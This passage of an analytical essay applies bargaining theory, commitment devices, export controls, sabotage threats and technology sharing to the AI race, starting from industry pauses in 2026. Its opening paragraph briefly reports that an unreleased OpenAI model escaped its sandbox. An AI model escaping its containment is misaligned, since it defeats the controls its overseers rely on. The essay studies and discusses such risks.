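OpenAI and Anthropic both held back in 2026, at some loss to themselves. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It also gave up releasing the successor to its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, because the new model had done worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Anthropic announced in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

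On 30 November, Anthropic went further by pausing the general release of new advanced models and postponing the first stage of training its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees are following.

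None of this would have happened if companies always raced when they could, but a short pause can serve a company's own interest even while its rival races. In the running example, a pause that lowers a company's expected share of control from 50 to 48 percent is worthwhile if it also lowers the risk of the race from 40 to 38.4 percent. After a model escapes, a company has good reason to think that more safety work would achieve that, and to fear how customers and regulators would react to a second escape.

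Pausing may also have hurt OpenAI less than it seemed to. In September, the company was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Chips that are not training a model can serve customers. OpenAI nevertheless says that the September pause did hurt its competitive position (Free Press Journal, *ChatGPT Turns 4*).

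Anthropic's delay in November is harder to explain this way. Amodei says no safety incident caused it, and the company announced it 11 days after its stock market debut, when investors were presumably watching closely. He describes the delays as costly, but smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time. The company's leaders may care about more than profit, or they may expect a reputation for caution to be profitable.

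A company that kept an earlier promise while a rival overtook it would be strong evidence that promises can outweigh the option to race. If every pause counted as proof that racing had become less valuable, nothing could count against the claim. Incidents, test results and precaution, rather than any earlier promise, seem to have caused the pauses of 2026. Anthropic's written policy was a poor guide to whether the company would pause, since the company dropped its duty to pause in February and still chose a costly delay in November.

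### From separate pauses to a common limit

During the autumn, both companies asked for limits that would bind their rivals too. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for voluntary slowdowns until the laboratories had common safety standards. Siddiqui reported on 11 September that Altman had used a staff meeting to discuss a voluntary pause coordinated with other laboratories. The next day, Amodei published his first essay on pacing, and Anthropic committed on its own to *embedded evaluators*, outside experts with the same access as employees.

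The White House accord of 29 September recommended similar steps across the industry. It is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would mainly risk its reputation. Outside audits could increase that risk by exposing breaches, but the accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so racing would not breach it.

Pachocki proposed on 22 November that developers agree not to exceed a common level of capability until they can monitor their models better. Everyone must be able to recognise that limit, and he suggested basing it partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear at around 0.68 to 0.70. Exame points out that laboratories use different data, so their scores are not comparable,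 and that later stages of training can make a model more capable without changing its score. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures. OpenAI has said it will publish its own perplexity figures despite their value to competitors.

Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In his November essay, Amodei asks for legislation, including limits on how fast AI can improve itself, because he doubts that voluntary measures will bind every company. This fits the penalty account well. A law would raise L for every developer at once and remove most of the antitrust risk. However, a company that doubts such a law will pass risks little by calling for it. Amodei still rejects a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build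 advanced AI first, which amounts to a rival clause between countries.

### What a leading state can promise

Promises between states have to survive larger changes in power. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could credibly promise not to use a decisive lead in AI to threaten other countries' survival, so that a rival doesn't attack out of fear. Such a promise is about what the leader does after winning, but it also affects the decision to race. In the running example, a country that holds back while its rival races gets 0.6, compared with 1.0 if it races too. If it could count on keeping an eighth of strategic control after losing, holding back would be worth 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.0, and it would no longer gain by racing.

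Patell and Guest see two main obstacles. One is that a penalty large enough to deter a country today may be trivial once AI has made that country far more powerful. A promise to hold back has the same weakness. If the value of full control doubles from 4 to 8, the gain from racing alone rises from 0.7 to 2.1, so L has to triple. The other obstacle is that a government's intentions can change when new leaders take office or dominance comes within reach.

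The table compares four ways of making a promise costly by applying each, at a cost of 0.7, to a promise to hold back in the running example.

| Method | When the country pays | Example | Remaining gain from racing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | 0.7 |
| Instalments | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad | 0.7 |
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge | 0 |
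| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps the promise | Assets held in escrow | 0 |

Sunk costs and instalments leave the temptation to race unchanged because the country incurs them whether or not it races. Patell and Guest argue that they also fail as evidence of good intentions, because an aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one by reassuring its rivals and so would incur them too. In the earlier example of two companies, by contrast, the one that dreaded a catastrophe had more to gain from trust.

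A public pledge works only if someone will punish a breach. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant country might no longer care what others thought. Putting assets in escrow avoids this problem, but the assets would have to be worth as much as the gain from breaking the promise. Patell and Guest also consider *foreclosure guarantees*, which would make a breach impossible, for example through AI systems that reliably refuse to help threaten another country. Developers do not yet know how to build such systems, and rivals would have to verify that there were no secret systems without this restriction.

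Rivals are easier to reassure if they are unsure that a decisive lead is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one against them. Several imperfect measures together might then be enough. The promise also might not have to last forever, since a rival that expects to catch up needs protection only until it does.

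## Changing the fallback before and during talks

A promise lowers the value of racing by attaching a penalty to it. Parties can also change that value directly, for example by buying chips before talks start, cutting off a rival's supply or threatening to wreck its data centres. Under Nash's rule, A gets half the joint value plus half the difference between the two fallback payoffs. A therefore gains as much by lowering B's fallback payoff by 0.1 as by raising its own by 0.1. A party that expects to bargain has a reason to do both, even if it never intends to race.

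### Choosing what to threaten

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory of bargaining to cases where the parties can make threats. Each party announces before the talks what it will do if they fail, and must carry out that threat if they do. A chooses the threat that maximizes its own fallback payoff minus B's, and B chooses the threat that minimizes this difference.

In the running example with equal parties, the difference is zero if both threaten to race. If A threatens to race and B says it would hold back, the difference is 3.2 − 0.6 = 2.6, and A gets 3.8 of the joint value of 5.0. Each party therefore threatens to race, whatever the other says. The same is true in the trust dilemma where a lone racer is as dangerous as two. There, a party that said it would hold back while its rival threatened to race would get 1.6 instead of 2.5.

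A party may even threaten something it would prefer not to do. If B, the laggard, expects 30 percent of the control, it would rather let A race alone (a payoff of 0.6) than race against A (0.52). If A expects B to drop out, the fallback payoffs are 3.2 for A and 0.6 for B, and Nash's rule gives B 1.2. If A believes that B would race anyway, B gets 2.02. The threat therefore raises B's payoff by 0.82 if the talks succeed, while carrying it out would lower B's payoff by only 0.08 if they fail. However, B would have difficulty making A believe the threat.

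*A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) finds that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts than in Nash's one-off setting. AI developers deal with each other repeatedly, but a race may leave no later round in which B could benefit from having kept its word.

### Worse technology for better terms

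Economists have studied these incentives most closely in climate negotiations. In a 1992 working paper, *Global environmental problems and the strategic choice of technology*, Konrad argues that a country may choose a technology that makes cutting emissions expensive, even when a better one costs no more. The choice commits the country to cutting little, so other countries cut more. If the countries negotiate later, the choice also improves that country's fallback position relative to the others'. Buchholz and Konrad published an article under the same title in 1994.

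Beccherle and Tirole (2010), in *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements*, ask what happens when countries know they will negotiate a treaty later. In one of their examples, two regions start with polluting equipment and can convert some of it before the talks and some after. Suppose converting a share x of a region's equipment costs 5x² in each period, and the pollution from a region's whole stock would harm each region by 1.

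Under a treaty signed at the start, the regions would count the harm to both of them, 2 in total. Each would convert equipment until the next unit cost 2, which means converting 20 percent per period and 40 percent by the end. Without a treaty, each region would count only the harm to itself and convert 10 percent per period, or 20 percent by the end.

If the regions expect a treaty in the second period, they convert only 10 percent of their equipment beforehand and another 20 percent in that period. Early conversion benefits both regions equally whether or not the talks succeed, so it raises both fallback payoffs and adds nothing to the surplus. The region that paid for it therefore cannot ask the other for anything in return. By the end, the regions have converted 30 percent instead of 40, so the delay causes more pollution even after the treaty is in force.

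Beccherle and Tirole give several reasons for this. One is the *brinkmanship effect*, in which a lax policy commits a region to polluting more if the talks fail and so lowers the other region's fallback payoff. This effect matters most to a region with strong bargaining power. A region with weak bargaining power gets little more than its fallback payoff, so it prepares for the talks to fail, in which case it would have less use for clean equipment. If damage rises ever faster with total pollution, a region can also pollute more to force the other to cut back. In some versions of the model, these effects are strong enough that delayed talks lead to more pollution than no talks.

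The same reasoning applies to safety research that would make an AI race less dangerous. Suppose A and B are equal, and A could lower the risk of the race from 40 to 30 percent. Both fallback payoffs would rise by 0.3, so the terms would stay the same and A's effort would gain it nothing if the talks succeeded. If A expects 70 percent of the control, a safer race improves its terms from 2.98 to 3.06 and worsens B's. A laggard that expects to bargain therefore has a small incentive to keep the race dangerous.

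Beccherle and Tirole suggest that if countries cannot yet agree on an ambitious treaty, they should at least limit the pollution permits they issue in advance, because those permits commit them to higher emissions later. Governments that are not ready for a pacing agreement could similarly start by limiting new data centres or long-term chip orders, which would otherwise strengthen each side's bargaining position before the talks.

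### A build-up that pays only because of the talks

A developer may spend money on capability that it would not buy for an actual race. Suppose A and B are equal and will negotiate a pause next year. A can start a rushed development programme now for 0.15. If the talks fail, the programme will give A 60 percent of the control instead of 50 but raise the risk of the race from 40 to 45 percent. Before the cost of the programme, racing would then be worth 0.55 × 3.4 − 0.8 = 1.07 to A and 0.55 × 2.6 − 0.8 = 0.63 to B.

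| What A expects | A's payoff without the programme | A's payoff with the programme |
|---|---|---|
| A race, with no talks | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| An even split, signed today | 2.50 | 2.35 |
| Talks next year, under Nash's rule | 2.50 | 2.57 |

A would not start the programme if it expected a race, because the extra danger cancels most of the benefit. Nor would it start the programme if it could sign an even split today. It does so only if it expects to bargain, because the programme widens the difference between the fallback payoffs by 0.44 and so improves A's terms by 0.22. B's terms worsen by the same amount, and the programme adds nothing to the joint value.

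B has the same incentive. If both start a programme and the talks succeed, their terms are equal again, but each gets 2.35, which is less than if neither had started one. If the second programme raises the risk of the race to 50 percent and the talks fail, each gets 0.55 instead of 1.00.

The programme is also more attractive when the talks look promising. A gains 0.07 from the programme if the talks succeed and loses 0.08 if they fail, so A starts it only if it thinks the chance of failure is below about 47 percent. Good news about the talks could therefore lead A to start a build-up.

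A bargaining rule that responds less to fallback payoffs would weaken this incentive. If the terms responded only 60 percent as strongly as Nash's rule predicts, as in the free bargaining that Anbarci and Feltovich observed in 2013, the programme would improve A's terms by 0.13, which is less than its cost, so neither party would start one. The parties could adopt such a rule deliberately, for example by setting equal quotas or basing quotas on each side's computing power at a date before anyone expected talks. The rule would still have to give the leader at least as much as it expects from a race.

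### Latent capability as leverage

A party can gain leverage from *latent capability*, the ability to develop a technology quickly without having done so, even if it never races. In the running example, the laggard, B, would rather race than let the leader, A, race alone if B expects more than a third of the control. If B expects 30 percent, A can expect it to drop out, which leaves B with terms worth 1.2. At 35 percent, racing is worth 0.64 to B, slightly more than the 0.6 from dropping out. A then has to take the threat seriously, and B's terms improve by 0.94 to 2.14 without B having to race.

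The history of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that states can win concessions by being able to develop a weapon, even if they have not done so. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, describes how the United States and the Soviet Union agreed by the end of 1966 that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states without it. Many of those states objected that this would permanently divide the world into states with nuclear weapons and states without them. A 1958 American intelligence estimate had judged several of the objecting states capable of developing nuclear weapons within a decade.

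The superpowers began revising the draft in the second half of 1967. By the time the UN General Assembly approved it in June 1968, it also guaranteed access to civilian nuclear technology and required all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful use. Stafford and Trager argue that the superpowers conceded this because several states could credibly threaten to develop their own weapons soon.

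Some scholars dispute that this was a bargain. Stafford and Trager cite Swango, who argues that the United States had not committed to helping states that gave up nuclear weapons, and that it shared nuclear technology with some that stayed outside the treaty. In a chapter of the RAND volume *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the treaty succeeded because it let the leading powers coordinate their interests and put more pressure on states that might have undermined it. Security guarantees from nuclear-armed allies gave some governments another reason to forgo their own weapons.

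The timing supports the leverage account, since the superpowers' original plan had no guarantee of civilian technology and one was added after other states had objected. But the guarantee covered every state that joined, including many that were far from being able to build a bomb, so it is hard to tell how much of the concession was due to latent capability and how much to the superpowers' wish for a large membership.

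The concession of civilian nuclear help may also have strengthened the weapons capability it was meant to contain. Stafford and Trager report some evidence that states receiving this help are more likely to pursue weapons, though one of the studies behind that evidence also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. About 40 countries could develop nuclear weapons, and nine have done so.

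### Export controls

Several policies could change the value of an AI race before talks begin. The table shows their effects in the running example, where the leader, A, expects 60 percent of the control and the laggard, B, expects 40 percent. It includes the stated costs of sabotage but not the costs of the other policies.

| Policy | Payoffs if the talks fail (A, B) | Terms under Nash's rule (A, B) |
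|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24, 0.76 | 2.74, 2.26 |
| Export controls cut B's share to 30%, and B would still race | 1.48, 0.52 | 2.98, 2.02 |
| Export controls cut B's share to 30%, and B would drop out | 3.20, 0.60 | 3.80, 1.20 |
| B sabotages A's project, which makes the race even but costs each side 0.2 | 0.80, 0.80 | 2.50, 2.50 |
| A shares technology until the race is even | 1.00, 1.00 | 2.50, 2.50 |

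Export controls on chips lower B's payoff from racing and raise A's, which makes B more willing to sign and A less willing. If the controls gave A more than about two-thirds of the expected control, A would no longer pay for enough monitoring to deter itself from cheating on an equal pause. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) note in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that successive American administrations have used export controls alongside other measures meant to promote innovation at home and deny key technology to competitors.

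Controls can also give A terms that B will not keep. If they made B drop out, Nash's rule would leave B with about 14 percent of the control under the agreement, worth 1.2. B could still hope for 3.2 by racing in secret while A paused. If B would get 0.6 when inspectors found its programme in time, deterring it would take a 77 percent chance of timely detection and more than five times as much monitoring as B would be willing to pay for. A leader that wants a lasting pause may therefore have to offer its rival better terms than its controls would let it demand.

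Controls seem unlikely to create such a lead. Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI lacks the choke points of technologies that depend on rare materials or specialised factories. They note that the Chinese developer DeepSeek kept producing competitive models despite American restrictions on advanced chips, and they expect the United States and China to remain roughly level. DeepSeek's success shows that the restrictions did not stop Chinese developers, but it does not show how much, if at all, the restrictions slowed them.

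A government can also offer to lift its controls as part of an agreement. Stafford and Trager count not imposing export controls as a way of sharing technology. However, if the agreement later collapsed, B would keep the chips A had already delivered and return to the race in a stronger position.

### Sabotage and preventive attack

A laggard can lower the leader's payoff from racing by threatening to sabotage the leader's project. Suppose a successful attack would make the race even and reduce each side's payoff by 0.2. A laggard that expected 40 percent of the control would get 0.80 by attacking and 0.76 by racing without attacking. If it expected 45 percent, it would get 0.88 without attacking and would have no reason to carry out the threat. In this example, the threat is credible only when the laggard expects less than about 42 percent, so a growing lead makes sabotage more likely.

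If A believes the threat, the terms move from 2.74 and 2.26 to 2.50 each. The threat can also help an agreement last, because a party that cheats may lose its secret programme as well as its partner's restraint. But the laggard with 40 percent gains only 0.04 by attacking, so even a small expected loss from retaliation would make its threat not credible.

In the RAND volume, Karl Mueller considers how the United States and China could discourage such attacks by protecting their data centres, threatening retaliation or reassuring each other. Protection is expensive, and an attacker can choose the weakest target, including researchers and power supplies. The threat of retaliation in kind may not deter a state that is behind in the race, because that state has less to lose if both sides' projects are damaged. Nuclear weapons probably discourage a large attack, but they are a much less credible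 response to a hacked model or a fire at a power station, particularly if nobody can prove who was responsible.

Protecting AI infrastructure can conflict with reassuring rivals. Mueller cites Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang on the possibility of deliberately leaving American AI infrastructure open to preventive attack, so that rivals know they could respond if the United States misused its lead. Hardening data centres would remove this reassurance. Mueller points out that such an arrangement would be difficult, because the infrastructure is large, has many backups and belongs mostly to private companies.

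A *preventive attack*, which aims to stop a rival's progress before it becomes more dangerous, is most tempting when a state expects its position to get worse. Suppose B expects 40 percent of the control today, but new export controls will cut this to 30 percent next year and force it to drop out. Next year, an agreement would be worth 1.2 to B, and failed talks 0.6. If B attacks now, it gets 0.80 and the talks end. B therefore prefers to attack if it thinks the chance of an agreement next year is below one in three.

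An agreement today would be worth 2.26 to B, far more than an attack. The danger lies between the announcement of a policy that will weaken B and the time when B can sign an agreement. A leader using export controls as leverage would therefore be safer if it offered talks when it announced the controls, on terms that did not worsen as they took effect.

China may not want to attack. Mueller suggests that its leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first and then use the technology more effectively, which would give them more reason to spy on American projects than to destroy them. He also stresses that decisions depend on what leaders believe about AGI, and advises the leading state not to exaggerate AGI's military potential. Boasting about the value of winning may be meant to strengthen the leading state's bargaining position, but it also leads the laggard to expect a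 worse outcome from coming second.

Other contributors to the volume disagree about whether a faster race would make attacks less likely. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when states cannot tell how far their rivals have got, and that a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage argues that speed leads developers to neglect safety and security. Transparency could help two governments agree on what each would get without a deal, but they can be more transparent without racing faster.

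### Making second place safer

States can also lower the value of winning by making second place safer. James Fearon argues in the RAND volume that AGI would not free its owner from nuclear deterrence unless it enabled either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them. A first strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test together, so even a very capable system could not reliably estimate the strike's chance of success. The rival could add decoys, hide weapons in new places or move submarines into large lakes. If it faced a perfect missile defence, it could deliver weapons by other means.

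Fearon concludes that AGI would give its owner limited leverage over a nuclear-armed state, even if the owner had a much larger economy. If this halves the value of full control in the running example, from 4 to 2, racing alone is worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.6, the same as mutual restraint, so a country gains nothing by cheating. A country whose rival is racing would get 0.4 by racing too and 0.6 by holding back. An agreement would therefore no longer depend on inspectors finding secret programmes in time.

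Unlike a promise from the leader, a secure nuclear force does not require the laggard to trust anyone. But strengthening that force can be dangerous. Fearon notes that American missile defence plans appear to have contributed to Russia's development of new weapons such as Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. Some of the countermeasures he describes, such as missiles that need no communication after launch or devices hidden in an adversary's country, would make an accident or a false alarm more dangerous.

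The argument also has limits. Fearon accepts that early users of military AI might seize territory peripheral to a rival's interests, and he has no settled view on the danger of AI systems acting on their own. Deterrence does little for countries without nuclear weapons and does not protect a company's market share.

### Sharing technology to keep laggards out

Instead of weakening a laggard, a leader can pay it to stay out of the race. In the running example, a laggard that expects 40 percent of the control gets 0.76 by racing and 0.6 by staying out, so a payment of 0.16 is enough. The leader still gains, because its payoff rises from 1.24 to 3.2 if it races alone. But once the leader is so far ahead that the laggard expects less than a third of the control, the laggard no longer wants to race, and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this may race before it falls that far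 behind.

Stafford and Trager propose sharing technology to get around this problem. In their model, two states accumulate knowledge of basic AI, and one discovery may turn out to be a *transformative AI* that gives the first state to reach it a large and lasting advantage. Research is expensive and can cause accidents that harm both states. Under the proposed deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both resume racing.

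When the leader shares its technology, the laggard gains more from staying out of the race and keeps the ability to race if the leader stops sharing. The leader gives up some of the benefit of its discoveries, but it avoids the laggard's accidents and is certain to reach transformative AI first.

In some cases, the deal works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, winning has a payoff of 1 per period and losing has a payoff of −4. With a gap of one discovery, the laggard would rather race. With two, both states keep to the deal. With three or more, the leader stops sharing because it no longer fears the laggard enough. If the payoff for losing were only −1, the leader would not share at any gap. Higher stakes can therefore make a deal possible, because they give the leader a stronger reason to keep a close rival out of the race.

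Sharing can survive even when one side cannot monitor the other. A laggard that researches in secret still pays for the research and may cause an accident that exposes the program. If transformative AI is probably a long way off, the small chance of winning may not justify secret research. But the model assumes that a state can share basic technology without bringing the laggard any closer to transformative AI than the agreed gap allows, which may be hard to do with general-purpose models.

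The deal also leaves the leader racing. In the running example, a race by the leader alone is worth a combined 3.8 to the two parties, compared with 5.0 for a mutual pause. Technology sharing could keep other states out of a race between two leaders, but would not by itself slow the leaders.

Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree on ways to tell military AI from civilian AI, such as watermarks or separate hardware. Members would get better access to technology and government contracts, while outsiders would face stricter rules, which would make staying outside less attractive. Similar pressure worked on the American chemical industry, which faced losses of up to $600 million a year if the Chemical Weapons Convention shut it out of regulated markets.

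The proposal would make military AI easier to observe but would not limit how fast anyone developed it. Vaynman and Volpe also accept that it could work only if a secret advantage were small and short-lived, and if reaching AGI first would not let a state eliminate its adversaries. A state that believed the opposite would expect to lose more by being overtaken than by being shut out of the cartel.
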